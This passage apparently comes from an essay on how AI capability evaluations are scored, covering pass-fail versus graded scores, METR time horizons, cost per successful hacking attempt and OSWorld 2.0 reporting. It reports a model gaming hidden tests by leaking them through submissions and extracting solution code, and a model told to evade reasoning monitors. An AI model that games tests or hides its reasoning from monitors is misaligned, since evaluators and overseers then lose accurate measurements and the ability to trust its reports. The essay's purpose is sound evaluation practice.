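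Pass-fail scoring created a floor effect on the hardest problems. Of 14 models with reported results on RE-Bench, six had success rates of 0 and another six were at 11% or below. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of its attempts and an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 11%, although the newer model was clearly better on HCAST (58% against 46%). With about eight attempts at each of seven problems, those rates correspond to roughly two passes for the newer model and six for the older one. This loss of information seems acceptable when measuring how long a task AI can finish, but it is more serious when the score is meant to give early warning of research ability.

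#### Code that passes but isn't ready

A pass-fail score also depends on how much the grader checks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. It passed the project maintainers' own tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time (give or take 19 points). METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand for faults such as formatting errors and missing functions, tests or documentation, and found that none was ready to merge as it stood.

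Zero out of 15 is consistent with a true rate of up to 18%. A rough graded score is more useful than either 38% or 0%. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original tasks took, so the agent had saved perhaps two-thirds of the work. But only four of the reviewed attempts had passed, and METR calls its time estimates very rough.

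Whether this drop matters for safety depends on the threat. A maintainer can reject useful code because it lacks documentation, but malicious code still runs without it. An evaluator who lowered a danger estimate because the code was untidy would be applying the wrong standard.

#### One model, three horizons

METR (2026) ran its time-horizon tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

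| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

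METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* explains that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

Suppose a developer had promised extra protections at a horizon of 16 hours. The standard estimate is below 16 hours, but its interval includes that threshold, so under the 2024 protocol the developer would have to run more tests or treat the model as over the threshold. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle how to count cheating. METR instead used benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. That approach was sensible given the unreliable measurement,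 though OpenAI was supplying evidence about its own model.

### The price of one success

An average score, graded or not, can be a poor guide to danger when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

On one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved.

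The second figure may be too high for an attacker who ends unpromising attempts early. Successful attempts cost only $7.15 on average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts run until they hit a limit. If we assume that every success came within the first $10 of spending, an attacker who stopped each attempt at $10 would pay about $240 per success.

Two hypothetical agents each cost $40 per attempt. The first always stops after completing 90% of an attack. The second completes the whole attack 4% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. Their graded scores are 0.90 and 0.04, but only the second ever produces a complete attack, at $1,000 on average. For an attacker who can retry freely or choose among many targets, the rare full success matters more than the high average score.

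The order can reverse if a person works with the agent, because someone skilled enough to do the last 10% would find the first agent far more useful. Irregular also notes that a failed attack on a single well-defended target may alert the defenders, so the chance of success in the first few attempts can matter more than cost. The second agent has a 4% chance of success per attempt, while the first agent's chance depends on the person working with it.

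If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent. After n failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so the cost per success could be as low as a third of the total spent. An evaluator who spent $10,000 on many failed attempts can therefore rule out a cost per success below roughly $3,300. Evaluators should also report the number of tokens used, because prices fall.

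### Why 72.6% and 20.6% don't compare

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median human completion time is about 1.6 hours. The grader checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The main measure is the full-credit rate, but the paper also reports the average graded score, which it calls the partial score.

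The best system in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, had a full-credit rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8% in the same run. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 72.6%, which OpenAI's results table labels as a partial score. Comparing that score with Opus 4.8's full-credit rate, instead of its partial score, would wrongly suggest that computer use had improved more than threefold.

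Even 54.8% and 72.6% aren't fully comparable. OpenAI used the August version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work offline, which *RSIAgent* (2026) puts at 82 of the 108. The set-ups also differ, because *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent run text commands on the test computer, while the original baselines mostly relied on the mouse and keyboard. The safest comparisons are within OpenAI's table, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

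Can a reader work out Astra's full-credit rate from its partial score? If f is the full-credit rate and m is the average score on unfinished tasks, then

partial score = f + (1 − f)m

Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% credit on the tasks it didn't finish. If Astra earned the same average, its partial-credit score of 72.6% would mean it completed 52% of its tasks. If Astra averaged 65.5% on unfinished tasks, it would have completed 20.6%, the same share as Opus 4.8. Stronger models in the original tests tended to earn more on unfinished tasks, so Astra's completion rate is probably below 52%, but the partial-credit score can't narrow the range further. If a safety rule applied to systems that complete half of these tasks, the 72.6% score wouldn't show whether the rule covered Astra.

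The original results show how loosely the two scores are connected:

| Model and set-up | Partial score | Full-credit rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 48.9% | 18.2% |

The partial scores are practically identical, while the full-credit rates differ by up to 5.5 percentage points. That gap is only six tasks and could be due to chance. The pattern is clearer on long tasks. None of the plotted models completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

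*OSWorld 2.0* concludes from the two scores that extra computing "buys partial credit, not completion", but this is doubtful. Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was only 5 points higher, while its full-credit rate was almost 8 points higher. The comparison can't isolate the effect of computing because the models differ, but it is some evidence against the claim.

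### Reporting practices

The case for publishing both scores is the strongest, because it rests on arithmetic and publishing both requires no extra work once the attempts have graded scores. Otherwise, developers could quote partial credit for products and full success for dangers. Both scores should cover the same tasks, as they do in *RSIAgent*, which also discloses that a set-up failure left one of its 82 tasks without a valid score and that it counted the task as 0. This can change either average by at most 1.2 points, half the gap between Astra and Opus 5 on OpenAI's version of the test. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) also gives both scores. Its largest model has a slightly higher full-credit rate than Opus 4.8 (21.2%) and a slightly lower partial score (53.3%), so which model ranks higher depends on the score used.

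An evaluator should also fix the scoring rule before seeing the results. METR's protocol requires this so that outsiders can hold developers to their commitments. For GPT-5.6 Sol, someone free to choose among three defensible rules could have reported anything from 11 hours to more than 270. This example is stronger evidence of the problem than evidence that fixing the rule solves it, and evaluators can't anticipate every new trick when they set a rule. If they have to change the rule, they can also publish the result under the old one.

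The rule should specify which runs count. OpenAI's scores for Astra and its rivals are each the highest result across different levels of reasoning effort. Taking the maximum suits a danger test, where the evaluator wants to know the most a system can do. On a product benchmark, it can overstate how well a system will perform for customers who mostly run it at lower settings.

The evidence for hiding the criteria is mixed. In METR's review of open-source tasks, the agent couldn't see the tests, and METR found no code written to fit them. But in several runs the agent found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the hidden tests directly. Hiding the criteria makes it harder to tailor an answer to them, but the evaluator must also block the agent's access to the test files and the solutions.

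There is better evidence for reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did, because doing so has changed results. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people then review those runs and correct the scores. Without that work, METR's only figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been the estimate of more than 270 hours. The review is slow, and a full evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

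Reviewers who are short of time should choose which runs to read first based on whether the incentive is to score high or low. On a product benchmark, they should start with the successes, to find points the system didn't earn. On a danger test, they should start with the failures, to find out whether a bug or poor tools stopped an agent that could have succeeded. METR's 2024 protocol requires reviewers to read every run that scores below the maximum.

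Transcripts may become less informative. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. Reviewers can rely more on the agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, if the evaluator keeps those records where the agent can't change them.
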